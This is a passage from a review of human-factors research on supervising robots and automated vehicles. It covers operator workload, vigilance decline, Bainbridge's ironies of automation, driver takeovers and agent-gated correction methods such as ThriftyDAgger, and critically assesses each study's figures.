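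Fixed rules about whose commands take priority can also help. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, set an order of priority for a two-armed robot that drills and fastens brackets. An emergency stop overrides everything, and limits on force and workspace come next. The operator's commands come third and apply while they grip the controller. The robot's own program acts only when nobody is overriding it. Ten novices reported a substantially lower workload when drilling with the robot's help than under direct control. Chen and colleagues didn't test other rules, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from these, but an operator who knows that gripping the controller gives them command has less to work out about who is in control.

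### Preferring the harder way

Operators don't always want the arrangement that is easier and works better. Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, had 24 people in virtual reality use a robot as a sheepdog to drive a flock of 25 simulated animals into a pen within 90 seconds. With direct control, participants steered the robot by joystick. With supervisory control, they pressed buttons for "flank left", "flank right", "drive" and "stop", and the robot worked out its own path as the flock moved.

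People penned an average of 20 animals with the commands and 10 with the joystick. Workload was 9.66 with the commands and 11.87 with the joystick on a 21-point scale, a difference of about 11 points on the usual scale of 0 to 100. People using the commands didn't have to handle steering or timing, because the robot kept adjusting its position to stay behind the flock. The commands also had herding knowledge built in. For example, the robot never cut through the flock, whereas joystick users had to discover that this scatters the animals. Some of the improvement therefore came from better tactics, which joystick users might also have learned from an on-screen guide.

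Yet 10 of the 24 preferred the joystick. One said, "I like to have control over the agent at all times." Another, who liked the commands, complained that the robot circled the flock too tightly and wanted a button to adjust the distance. When asked for their ideal controls, 14 people suggested a mixture of commands and direct steering. Supervisors may well be frustrated when they can see what the robot is doing wrong but can't correct it, even if the robot does better overall than they would.

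Preferences also depend on experience. *AssistDLO* (2026) tested assistance for handling flexible objects such as cables. Novices favoured help with the movement itself, while experts preferred visual help that left them in control. This result fits the case of the experienced man with quadriplegia and suggests that a robot maker who tests only novices will overestimate how much experts want the robot to do.

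### When load falls and when the work improves

Workload fell most clearly when steering was hard, the agent's mistakes were rare or easy to repair, and the operator could override it completely. The exceptions mostly lack one of these conditions. Steering was already easy for the man with quadriplegia, and fixed blending in the simulator left people struggling against the robot. The two-arm study adds the condition that operators know when the agent is about to act. All of these experiments used short attempts, so they can't show whether the advantage lasts when operators watch for long periods.

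Lower workload and better performance often occurred together, but neither guarantees the other. The NASA-TLX makes them look more closely linked than they are, because one of its six ratings is the person's opinion of their own performance. In the microscopy study, that rating accounts for about 10 of the 64 points by which workload fell. In the swarm experiment, people penned far fewer animals when the flock was loose than when it stayed together, but their workload ratings didn't differ significantly. Someone choosing a control method therefore needs to measure errors and completion times separately from workload.

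In the lunar experiment, the arrangement that people rated as less work was also less accurate at precise placement. One solution is for the agent to do the long, tedious movements and the human to do the delicate ones. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that works this way. Its software reaches for the object and then gives the user control for the grasp or release, because the software usually fails there. Together, the user and the software succeeded more often than the software did alone, and users reported less workload than when they controlled the arm directly.

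## Watching, lapses of attention and taking back control

The operators in the one-robot experiments had something to do every minute or so, which left little time for boredom. Many real supervisors watch a machine work properly for hours and then have to take over within seconds. People get worse at watching the longer they do it, even though it looks like the lightest part of the job. Researchers still disagree about whether watching is too demanding or not demanding enough.

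### Why attention fades

Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. In *Psychophysiological investigation of vigilance decrement*, Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) describe it as slower reactions or more errors over the course of a tedious monitoring task. They give the two usual explanations. A person with too little to do may become underaroused and stop directing attention to the task, or monitoring may use up a limited supply of attention.

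Exhaustion is the less intuitive explanation, but good evidence supports it. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) cites ultrasound measurements of blood flow to the brain that link the decline in performance to changes in mental resources. People are also less engaged and more distressed after vigilance tasks, especially hard ones. *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) adds that such tasks impose a substantial workload, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the watcher's mind has merely gone idle. Helton and Russell (2015) argue more narrowly that monitoring depletes the specific executive resources that direct thought and attention, not a general stock of willpower.

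Watching a screen can be hard work. Someone steering a robot arm has a reason to look at the gripper every second, because each movement of the stick changes the picture. Someone watching the arm for the first sign of a slipping grip has no such prompt. They have to keep deciding to look and remembering what a slip looks like, while repeatedly finding none.

Young and Stanton, in *Malleable attentional resources theory* (2002), propose instead that capacity shrinks when a task demands little. Suppose an operator has a capacity of 100 units, watching the arm takes 30, and a takeover takes 80. If capacity is fixed, the takeover is hard but possible. If capacity has shrunk to 60 during an easy hour of watching, the operator can't manage the takeover, but could have after an hour of steering.

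Both ideas predict that long, dull watches end badly, so an experiment has to look elsewhere to tell them apart:

| Change to the watch | If watching uses up capacity | If capacity shrinks when demand is low |
|---|---|---|
| Make the signals harder to see | Attention fades faster | Attention holds up better, within limits |
| Add a modest second task | Attention fades faster | Attention holds up better |
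| Spring a hard problem after a few easy minutes | The operator copes, having used little | The operator copes badly |

Young and Stanton's own evidence comes from a driving simulator, where they compared drivers' answers on a second task with the time the drivers spent looking at it. They interpreted fewer answers per second of looking as a sign of smaller capacity. But a relaxed driver in no hurry would produce the same result with full capacity.

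Sudden changes in demand are a more direct test. Helton, Shaw and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of warned and unwarned demand transitions on vigilance performance and stress*, found that these changes made people's later performance less steady and raised their distress, with or without a warning, but left overall efficiency the same. This is some evidence against a large loss of capacity, although the overall figure could hide a dip of a few seconds, and a supervisor may have only that long to respond.

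Both accounts could be right, but about different jobs. Searching a poor camera image for a faint sign of trouble may well exhaust people, while sitting in a car that steers itself down an empty road probably underloads them. The remedies conflict, though, because exhausted people need rest and underloaded people need something to do.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Fading attention would matter less if operators could recover quickly once an alarm sounded. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argues that automation damages this ability too. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. The argument goes roughly like this:

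1. Designers often regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate everything they know how to automate. The operator keeps whatever is left, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over needs manual skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions. After a long spell of only watching, the same person may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth.
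3. Taking over also needs a current picture of the plant, which takes time to form. Operators of manual plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.
4. A takeover usually happens because something is wrong. The operator then needs to be more skilled and less loaded than usual, but is out of practice and has to correct their own clumsy actions as well as the fault.
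5. Watching can't keep the operator ready. Even a highly motivated person can't pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm has to do the watching, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks.
6. The operator can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the plant uses a computer precisely where it is faster and takes more into account.

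Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on operator training.

This argument rests on experience and other people's studies, and some of its steps are stronger than others. The half-hour limit comes from laboratory work on vigilance, but in a control room, colleagues, phone calls and paperwork might keep an operator alert. Bainbridge doubts that paperwork helps, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. The loss of skill depends on how often the automation fails, and Bainbridge accepts that frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice. The claim that nobody can check the computer is weakest for machines whose mistakes are obvious, such as a gripper heading for the wrong cup.

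Bainbridge's point that good automation can hide a failure by compensating for it still applies. If a tank starts to leak, a controller that keeps the level constant will open the inlet valve further and further. The displayed level stays normal until the valve is fully open, and by then the leak may be large. An operator filling the tank by hand would have noticed the change much earlier. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously, and to monitor unusual movements of the controls as well as the results.

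Bainbridge also cites an early study by Ephrath in which computer aid added to operators' workload. The system performed worse with the aid because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's answers.

### Slower decisions after a failure

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human experts) help people with a navigation task. They varied how much control people kept, and then the expert system failed. People who had been out of the loop took longer to make decisions by themselves, and this slowness was associated with lower situation awareness. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness.

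The researchers considered several causes, including complacency and poorer feedback, and concluded that the change from active to passive processing was the most likely. People can agree with a recommended route without understanding the map, but they have to understand it to work out a route themselves. The result matters for Bainbridge's argument because an experiment is probably too short for skills to fade, so operators can evidently be slow to recover even when they still know how to do the job.

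If passivity is the problem, a designer might give the operator a part in each decision, even when the machine could decide alone. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores such intermediate levels of automation in a task where the situation keeps changing. The drawback is that each shared decision leaves the operator with work the automation was supposed to remove.

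### Does more automation always cost something?

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments to see whether there is a general trade-off. They ranked systems by *degree of automation*, which rises when a machine does more at one of the four stages, from acquiring information to acting, or takes on a later stage. As the degree of automation rose:

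- routine performance improved;
- workload fell while the automation worked;
- situation awareness fell;
- performance after a failure got worse.

The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. For the robot arm, software that outlines every rock within reach would therefore be safer than software that chooses the rock.

Whether a higher degree of automation is worth the operator's slower recovery from failures depends on how often the machine fails and how bad a failure is. Suppose the automation saves two minutes of work an hour and the machine fails once every 100 hours. It then saves 200 minutes between failures, so it saves time overall if the slower recovery adds less than 200 minutes. A team collecting rocks might accept that trade, but an airline couldn't, because saved minutes can't make up for a crash.

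Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the trade-off doesn't appear in realistic control-room work. They also share the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can predict from their parts. On this view, researchers should study complex workplaces directly and draw general principles from them, rather than deduce what will happen in a power station from experiments on simple tasks.

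This is a serious objection to using the trade-off to make predictions. Members of a control-room crew have colleagues, procedures and years of training, any of which might protect them from the effects seen in lone volunteers. But trained crews are scarce, so experiments with them tend to be small and can easily miss a real trade-off. It is safest to treat the trade-off as a good default for one person doing one task with little training, and as an open question for experienced crews.

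Simulator research for the US nuclear regulator supports part of the objection. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022), people acted as reactor operators in three-person crews and carried out emergency procedures. Under *management by consent*, the automation waited for the operator's approval, as some AI agents do before they act. Under *management by exception*, a higher level of automation, it went ahead unless the operator objected.

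The higher level did not consistently reduce workload. In some scenarios, particularly the simpler tasks, it raised time pressure and overall workload, though responses were sometimes faster. As with the three-second countdown on the robot arm, the operator avoids a button press but has to meet a deadline. Workload may rise more in simple tasks because approving them takes almost no effort, which leaves little work for the automation to remove.

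People also differ in how much automation suits them. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, tested the route-planning agent RoboLeader at several levels of autonomy. Workload fell and performance improved overall as autonomy rose. But people with good spatial ability did worse at the highest level, while those with poor spatial ability kept improving. An average over both groups would hide this difference.

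### What drivers do with spare attention

The most detailed evidence comes from cars, because millions of untrained people now supervise automated driving. Adaptive cruise control handles only speed and the distance to the car ahead. *Partial automation* also steers, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. A highly automated car lets the driver do something else until it signals the driver to take over.

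Even so, studies of the middle category disagree about workload. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, a recent meta-analysis, note that some studies find an unsuitable level of workload under partial automation and others find about the same level as in manual driving. The disagreement may partly reflect what drivers do while the system is driving. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier experiments, reports that with either system, drivers who turn to other tasks have worse situation awareness than in manual driving. According to the review, drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to attend to the road, whereas drivers in highly automated cars can look away.

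In *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) had 27 people drive a simulator for ten minutes by hand and ten minutes with partial automation, in counterbalanced order. The participants drove at 100 km/h on a straight road with no car in front, and passed ten billboards with company logos on each drive. Afterwards, the researchers gave them a surprise memory test on the logos.

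| | Manual | Partially automated |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand, 1 to 21 | 19.33 | 10.26 |
| Share of time looking at the road and mirrors | 65% | 42% |
| Total time looking at billboards | 3.24 s | 6.26 s |
| Billboards recognised, out of 10 | 4.43 | 6.00 |

The drivers remembered more of the billboards when the automation was on, so they were taking in things unrelated to driving, not just glancing at them. The researchers worry that this would make them slower to take back control, which is plausible, but no takeover happened in the experiment.

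Billboards account for very little of the lost attention, however. Each was visible for the last half-kilometre, or 18 seconds at that speed, so drivers had a billboard in view for about three minutes in total. If the share of time they spent looking at the road and mirrors fell from 65% to 42% over those three minutes, they would have looked at them for about 40 fewer seconds, and only three of those seconds went to the billboards.

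The workload figures are also strange. A rating of 19 out of 21 is very high for holding a steady speed on a straight road with no car in front and only 25 oncoming vehicles in ten minutes. The published confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.5 to 3 points, which doesn't fit a nine-point gap between the averages. Workload probably did drop, since other studies agree, but the reported size of the drop isn't reliable.

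Attention may fall further on drives longer than ten minutes. Jalal Eddine and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton in which drivers pressed a button whenever they saw a vehicle that had stopped in a dangerous position. Performance stayed steady when people drove by hand, but with partial automation they became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones and raised more false alarms. Biondi and colleagues found a similar pattern on real roads, where performance on the detection response task declined more steeply over time with partial automation than without it. We would expect the opposite if a lighter job simply left more attention to spare.

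### Watching the ground and the air

The difficulty of monitoring also depends on where threats can come from. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. Each trial began with about ten seconds of uneventful movement. Up to three other vehicles then converged on the monitored one, and the participant reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order. Threats to the car could start from eight positions on one level, and threats to the drone could start from 14 positions at three heights.

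People used camera views, a vest that vibrated on the side of the threat, or both. Averaged over these three conditions, workload was 4.7 for the car and 5.6 for the drone, a highly significant difference. But the drone was harder because it had more possible threats, a third dimension to think about and a more complicated vibration code. The researchers also did not fully counterbalance the order of the two vehicles.

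They also report lower situation awareness for the drone, but this result is weaker than it sounds because the drop came mostly from people rating the drone as more demanding, which the workload scores had already shown. They measured awareness with a questionnaire that adds people's ratings of their understanding and available attention, then subtracts their ratings of how demanding the situation was. With cameras alone, the total fell from 21.3 for the car to 16.0 for the drone. Higher demand ratings lowered the total by 5.6 points, which is more than the whole fall. Lower ratings for understanding took off another 2.1 points, while higher ratings for attention added 2.4.

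The vest raised the awareness scores without increasing workload, even with the screens switched off. Multiple resource theory would predict some benefit from using touch when the eyes are busy. But the simulator gave the vest the exact location of each threat, whereas people using the cameras had to find the threats themselves. A real vest's usefulness would depend on the quality of its sensors.

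Nobody controlled either vehicle by hand, so the experiment can't show whether watching is less work than driving or flying. But it suggests the answer could differ between vehicles, because the workload of watching varies.

### The takeover

When a driver supervising an automated car has to take over, they have a few seconds to look at the road, understand what is wrong, choose between braking and steering, and get control of the car. Someone driving by hand would have spread this work over minutes. The response load that automation removed returns all at once, when the driver already has an unusually large amount to perceive and decide.

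Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, tested whether drivers handle a takeover worse when they have something else on their mind. In a simulator, 38 drivers sat in a car that drove itself until a recorded voice asked them to take control, either because a pedestrian had walked into the road and stopped there or because a crashed or stopped vehicle was blocking the left lane. Before the request, the driver had been only watching, having a conversation, or doing the 2-back, a spoken memory test that involves comparing each item with the one two places earlier. Every driver did all six combinations and filled in the NASA-TLX after each takeover.

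Drivers who had only been watching took about 15.1 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to deal with the stationary car blocking the lane. A driver can choose a way round a stationary car and carry on, but a pedestrian might move again. Drivers braked more and varied their speed more when dealing with the pedestrian.

The added mental load made hardly any difference to the time, and the ratings went the wrong way:

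| Pedestrian hazard | Only watching | Conversation | Memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of takeover | 15.1 s | 14.6 s | 15.1 s |
| Mental demand | 3.9 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Effort | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Frustration | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

Drivers who had been doing the memory test reported significantly less mental demand, effort and frustration than drivers who had only been watching. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for a rare emergency is demanding, and that a second task gives drivers something definite to focus on. Another explanation they suggest is that drivers expected an emergency and neglected the memory test. Practice could also contribute if the drives without a task tended to come early.

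The body signals add less support than they appear to. Drivers had fewer brief rises in skin conductance, a sign of arousal, when they had a second task. But the number of rises per minute didn't differ significantly, so the periods of watching without a second task may just have been longer.

The results don't settle the dispute about vigilance. The second task made the job feel less demanding, which fits Young and Stanton's theory better than it fits exhaustion. But if capacity had shrunk while drivers only watched, their takeovers should have been worse than those of drivers with a second task, and they took the same time. The drives may have been too short for either shrinking capacity or exhaustion to have a visible effect on driving.

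These results don't show that distraction is harmless. Timing started when the driver first touched a pedal or turned the wheel, so the results leave out the time it took to notice the request and reach the controls. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the memory test runs from 2.4 seconds faster to 2.5 seconds slower, and a delay of that size matters a great deal when a pedestrian is in the road. The voice also told every driver when to act, so drivers didn't have to notice the problem themselves. Both extra tasks involved listening, and Azimi and colleagues cite other research in which reading led to slower and less stable takeovers than listening did, because readers looked at the road less.

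### After the switch

Workload doesn't drop immediately when the emergency ends. *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, Rowan's (2023) dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, studied automation that turns itself on and off to keep workload at a suitable level. Rowan built computer models of people doing the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, the simplified flight simulator, and checked them against three experiments with 40 people each. Workload stayed raised for a while after a task passed between manual and automatic control.

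This *residual load* makes sense. An operator who has just handed a task back still has to check that the automation has taken it and is doing it properly, and catch up on whatever else happened in the meantime. An operator who has just taken a task over is still working out its state.

Short periods of automation may not reduce workload much. If each switch between automated and manual control left some extra load for three minutes (an invented figure), an operator who switched every half-hour would carry that load 10% of the time. With a switch every four minutes, it would be 75% of the time, and the automation might add more effort than it saves.

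Averaging workload over the session hides these changes, as it did with the jammed gripper, and the hidden peak can exceed what a person can do. In another invented example, someone supervises a car for an hour. They work at 25% of capacity for 57 minutes, face a takeover that demands 110% for one minute, and spend the last two minutes at 40% while things settle down. Their average workload is only 27%. If their capacity had also shrunk by a fifth during the quiet period, the takeover would demand 138% of what was left.

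Making the automation more reliable lowers the supervisor's average workload but doesn't make an emergency any easier to handle. If the same emergency came once in ten hours, the average would fall to 25.2%, but the driver would have had a tenth of the practice.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring workload separately for each takeover and the few minutes after it. Azimi and colleagues partly did this by stopping the car for a questionnaire after every takeover, but drivers still had to cover the quiet stretch and the emergency in one set of ratings. Repeated short ratings or a continuous body signal could separate the two. The highest load and how long it lasted matter most for safety.

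## Who decides when the human steps in

In the takeover experiment with pedestrians, a recorded voice told drivers when to take control. Many supervisors get no such signal and have to notice the problem themselves. In a *human-gated* system, the human decides when to intervene, and so has to watch the agent the whole time. In an *agent-gated* system, which roboticists usually call "robot-gated", software in the agent triggers the call to the human, who can do something else until then. Agent-gating removes most of the watching, but it works only if the software can detect that the agent is about to fail.

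The most detailed evidence comes from robot learning. Researchers there record every intervention, because they use the interventions as training data.

### Learning from corrections

The simplest way to teach a robot by example is *behaviour cloning*. A person steers a robot's arm through a task a few dozen times, and a neural network learns to reproduce the person's movements. The method's main weakness is that it handles small errors poorly. For example, the gripper may have come down on a rock from directly above in every demonstration. If the trained robot drifts two centimetres to the left, no demonstration covers its position, so its next movement will probably be worse and the error will grow.

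Robots can learn from corrections to their own mistakes. The robot attempts the task, a person supplies the right movements when it goes wrong, and researchers add these to the training data. In the original method, DAgger, the expert supplies the right action for each state the robot reaches, but doesn't fully control the robot. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this can be unsafe, and that people give worse examples because the machine seems to lag behind their commands. In their human-gated version, the expert decides when to intervene and has complete control while doing so. In simulated and real driving, it worked better than DAgger or behaviour cloning.

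Experts don't always correct a robot well, even when they choose when to step in. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with steering robots supervised a simulated robot while it learned. They tended to step in when its progress stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections, so a good part of their effort achieved little.

### How ThriftyDAgger decides to call

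Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, developed an agent-gated method that limits how often the robot calls. In their main test, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The method works like this:

1. Start: a person demonstrates the task 30 times. Five neural networks learn from different random samples of the demonstrations.
2. Estimate novelty: at each step, the five networks each propose a movement. The more the proposals vary, the less familiar the situation probably is.
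3. Estimate risk: another network estimates the probability Q that the robot will finish the task from its current state. Risk is 1 − Q. This test is necessary because a familiar situation can still be difficult, such as a ring wedged against the side of the peg.
4. Call: the robot calls the human if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold.
5. Hand back: the human keeps control until the robot's proposed movement is close to the human's own and the risk has fallen below a second, lower threshold.
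6. Learn: the human's movements go into the training data, and the networks train again after each attempt.

The supervisor sets a budget, the share of time steps at which the robot may call, and this determines the calling thresholds. With a budget of 1%, each threshold sits at the 99th percentile of the novelty or risk values in states the robot has already visited. The robot therefore calls in roughly the most novel 1% and the riskiest 1% of situations, so the total can approach 2%. In the ring task, novelty triggered a call at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

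The risk threshold for handing control back is the median, far below the 99th percentile. With a single threshold, a robot whose risk hovered around it could pass control back and forth every few seconds. Thermostats also use two thresholds, for example turning the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21.

After training with both tests, the robot completed the ring task alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 when Hoque and colleagues removed either test.

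### Putting a number on the burden

To compare methods, Hoque and colleagues use a formula from LazyDAgger, their earlier method:

B = C × (L + I)

C is the number of switches from the agent to the human. L is the total delay from each switch to the human and back, and I is the average number of human actions per intervention. Both L and I are measured in time steps, with one action per step.

They tested four methods on ten people, who each supervised three simulated arms doing the ring task. Two of the methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, are older agent-gated ones. They call when they predict that the robot's movement would differ too much from the human's, and LazyDAgger has a stricter rule for handing back. The table assumes a switching delay of 10 steps:

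| Method | Who decides | Interventions (C) | Actions per intervention (I) | Burden (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | Agent | 7.9 | 22.7 | 258 |
| HG-DAgger | Human | 10.6 | 18.7 | 304 |
| LazyDAgger | Agent | 10.0 | 22.0 | 320 |
| SafeDAgger | Agent | 22.1 | 10.6 | 455 |

SafeDAgger had the shortest interventions but the highest burden, because people spent almost as long switching as steering.

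The formula doesn't count watching, so it understates the burden of HG-DAgger. Each session lasted 350 steps, and people using HG-DAgger had to watch all three robots throughout. They acted in 198 of those steps and only watched in about 152. If a step of watching counted half as much as a step of steering (an invented figure), the burden of HG-DAgger would rise from 304 to 380. HG-DAgger needed people's attention for 793 seconds, while ThriftyDAgger needed them at the controls for 365 seconds. Part of that difference arose because the computer took longer to display three robots at once.

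The ranking also depends on the situation. While a single robot was learning the ring task, a successful attempt took 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 1.49 interventions and 20.3 actions with HG-DAgger. If each switch adds a delay of 10 steps, the burden is 52 for ThriftyDAgger and 35 for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger has the lower burden only if each switch takes more than about 38 steps, because its strict rule for handing back control keeps the human at the controls for longer.

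The robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, and the one trained with HG-DAgger in 57. Hoque and colleagues take this as evidence that ThriftyDAgger chooses moments for intervention that are at least as informative as those a human expert chooses. But ThriftyDAgger's interventions were longer, and its robot learned from about 4,150 corrective actions, compared with about 1,700 for the HG-DAgger robot, so the extra data could explain much of the difference.

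### Three robots and a card game

In the three agent-gated conditions of the user study, people played a card-matching game and stopped to help a robot when they heard a chime. With HG-DAgger, they watched instead of playing. Everyone tried all four methods in random order.

| Method | Task successes | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | no card game |
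| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 17.7 |

People also reported less mental demand and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. Hoque and colleagues think HG-DAgger was tiring because people had to keep track of three robots, and SafeDAgger was frustrating because it kept interrupting them. On average, SafeDAgger interrupted them every 28 seconds and ThriftyDAgger every 79 seconds.

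People stopped playing the card game while they steered, which they would not normally do with a secondary task used to measure spare capacity. The number of pairs they found therefore depends heavily on how much free time they had. Outside their time at the controls, people had about 260 seconds with ThriftyDAgger, 194 with LazyDAgger and 165 with SafeDAgger, and they found roughly 7.6, 6.5 and 6.4 pairs per free minute. ThriftyDAgger's advantage over LazyDAgger came more from extra free time than from faster play. SafeDAgger interrupted people twice as often as LazyDAgger, but they found pairs at about the same speed, so the interruptions seem to have annoyed them more than they slowed them down.

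The workload ratings are the weakest part of the study. People rated only mental demand and frustration, on five-point scales, from memory after finishing all four conditions. The difference in successes is more convincing, since ThriftyDAgger's average was about two standard deviations above those of LazyDAgger and HG-DAgger.

### Making each intervention lighter

Agent-gating mainly reduces watching. Other methods try to reduce the steering that remains.

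One approach is to fix the handovers in advance. Mandlekar, Garrett and colleagues (2023), in *Human-In-The-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning*, had planning software do the easy movements, call a person for difficult steps such as fitting one part into another, and take back control when each step was complete. Fifteen people compared this with steering the robot throughout. With the handovers, average ratings fell from 74 to 36 for mental demand and from 75.7 to 29.3 for effort. The software doesn't have to detect that it is failing, because the plan already includes the calls. But someone has to specify which steps need a human, and the plan can't cover failures that nobody expected.

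Easy-IIL instead uses a second piece of software as an assistant teacher. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy-IIL*, had a person demonstrate each task once. The assistant then found the objects in their new positions and adapted the demonstrated path to fit. It provided most of the remaining demonstrations and corrections, and the person stepped in only when the task was close to failing. Compared with standard human-gated methods, the human's share of all actions fell nine- to tenfold, and the trained robots succeeded about as often. Raw NASA-TLX scores roughly halved:

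| Task | People | Best standard method | Easy-IIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball into a hoop | 10 | 56.5 | 25.3 |
| Chicken into a saucepan | 10 | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| Cup onto a holder | 5 | 62.5 | 28.8 |
| Toy duck into a cooker | 5 | 81.7 | 38.3 |

The drop is large and appears in all four tasks. Zhang and colleagues report p < 0.01 from a paired test, but an exact version of that test can't give a value below 0.03 with five people. They may have counted repeated trials separately or combined the tasks.

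Steering fell tenfold but workload fell much less, though the two reductions aren't strictly comparable. The smaller drop in workload is probably in part because people still had to watch the arm and decide when it was about to fail.

In *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the human decides when to intervene, but the robot keeps contributing during the correction. The robot's share of control depends on whether the human's and robot's commands agree, how familiar the situation is and how hard the person pushes. If the commands agree fully and the situation is completely familiar, a push at a tenth of full strength leaves the robot with a target share of about 96%. A full push reduces that target almost to zero, so the human effectively takes over.

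Fourteen novices used BlenDAgger and HG-DAgger to correct a real robot arm that was either putting a can in a cupboard or scooping almonds. They finished faster with BlenDAgger and spent fewer steps intervening, but the workload result was inconclusive. The Bayes factor of 0.54 means the ratings were about twice as likely if the methods caused the same workload as if they didn't, and that evidence is too weak to support either conclusion. The result fits the cup-stacking experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which agreement-based blending and plain takeover had similar workload scores. BlenDAgger more clearly improved learning. After corrections from experienced people, the robot succeeded alone in 70% of cupboard attempts with BlenDAgger, compared with 40% with HG-DAgger.

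### Fewer interventions as the agent learns

An operator who corrects a learning agent should have less to do over time, unlike one who steers a robot by joystick. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, measured this decline over four rounds of human-gated correction, in which the operator decides when to step in. Their operators took over by touching a grip on a small model of the robot's arms. Motors moved the model to match the real arms, so the two were already in similar positions when the operator took over. The researchers retrained the robot after every 25 attempts.

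On average across eight tasks, takeovers per attempt fell by 63.4% between the first and last rounds, and the time people spent in control fell by 72.0%, so the average takeover became about a quarter shorter. The success rate without human help rose from 25.6% before the corrections to 93.9% afterwards.

A smaller study checked whether the decline depended on the operator. Three people with different amounts of experience corrected a robot that was hanging mugs, for three rounds each. Their cumulative share of control fell in all three cases:

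| Operator | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| Second | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| Third | 16.4% | 14.7% |

Cumulative figures understate the improvement because they still include the first round. If all rounds took equally long, the operators were in control for about 10%, 13% and 14% of the last two rounds. The second operator, who intervened most at first, ended up close to the others.

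These numbers show that operators steered less, but not how much their workload fell. Ai and colleagues note that they measured only active takeovers and that operators kept supervising throughout. The remaining interventions were concentrated on difficult steps, such as lifting a basket with both grippers while moving the base and torso. An operator may therefore have a lower average load but a similar peak, with longer periods of watching in between, when vigilance tends to fade.

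Other researchers have found similar declines, sometimes within one working session, as in *Training in Deployment* (2026). *DeMaVLA* (2026), which describes a robot that folds clothes, treats the intervention rate as a practical sign of whether the robot needs more corrections. This is reasonable only if the supervisor is paying attention, and the rate can mislead even then. In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator supervised all 1,009 attempts at three real tasks. The human's share of control was similar under two training methods, although the robots they produced differed in skill. One method deliberately gave the robot more practice in difficult situations, which probably made more work for the supervisor. Researchers should therefore also test the robot alone on a fixed set of situations.

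### Missed requests and needless ones

The main risk of agent-gating is that the robot fails while its own estimates remain reassuring, so nobody gets a call. The ring experiments give an idea of how often this can happen. After training, Hoque and colleagues let each robot make 20 attempts with a human available to help:

| Method | Successes out of 20, with help available |
|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 20 |
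| ThriftyDAgger | 20 |
| SafeDAgger | 17 |
| LazyDAgger | 11 |

With LazyDAgger, nearly half of the attempts failed even though help was available. Some may have run out of time after a call for help, but missed or late requests are the most likely cause. ThriftyDAgger had no failures in 20 attempts, which is encouraging, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. During training, when the robots were less skilled, 10 of its 86 attempts failed. With a human watching and deciding when to step in, none of the 83 attempts failed.

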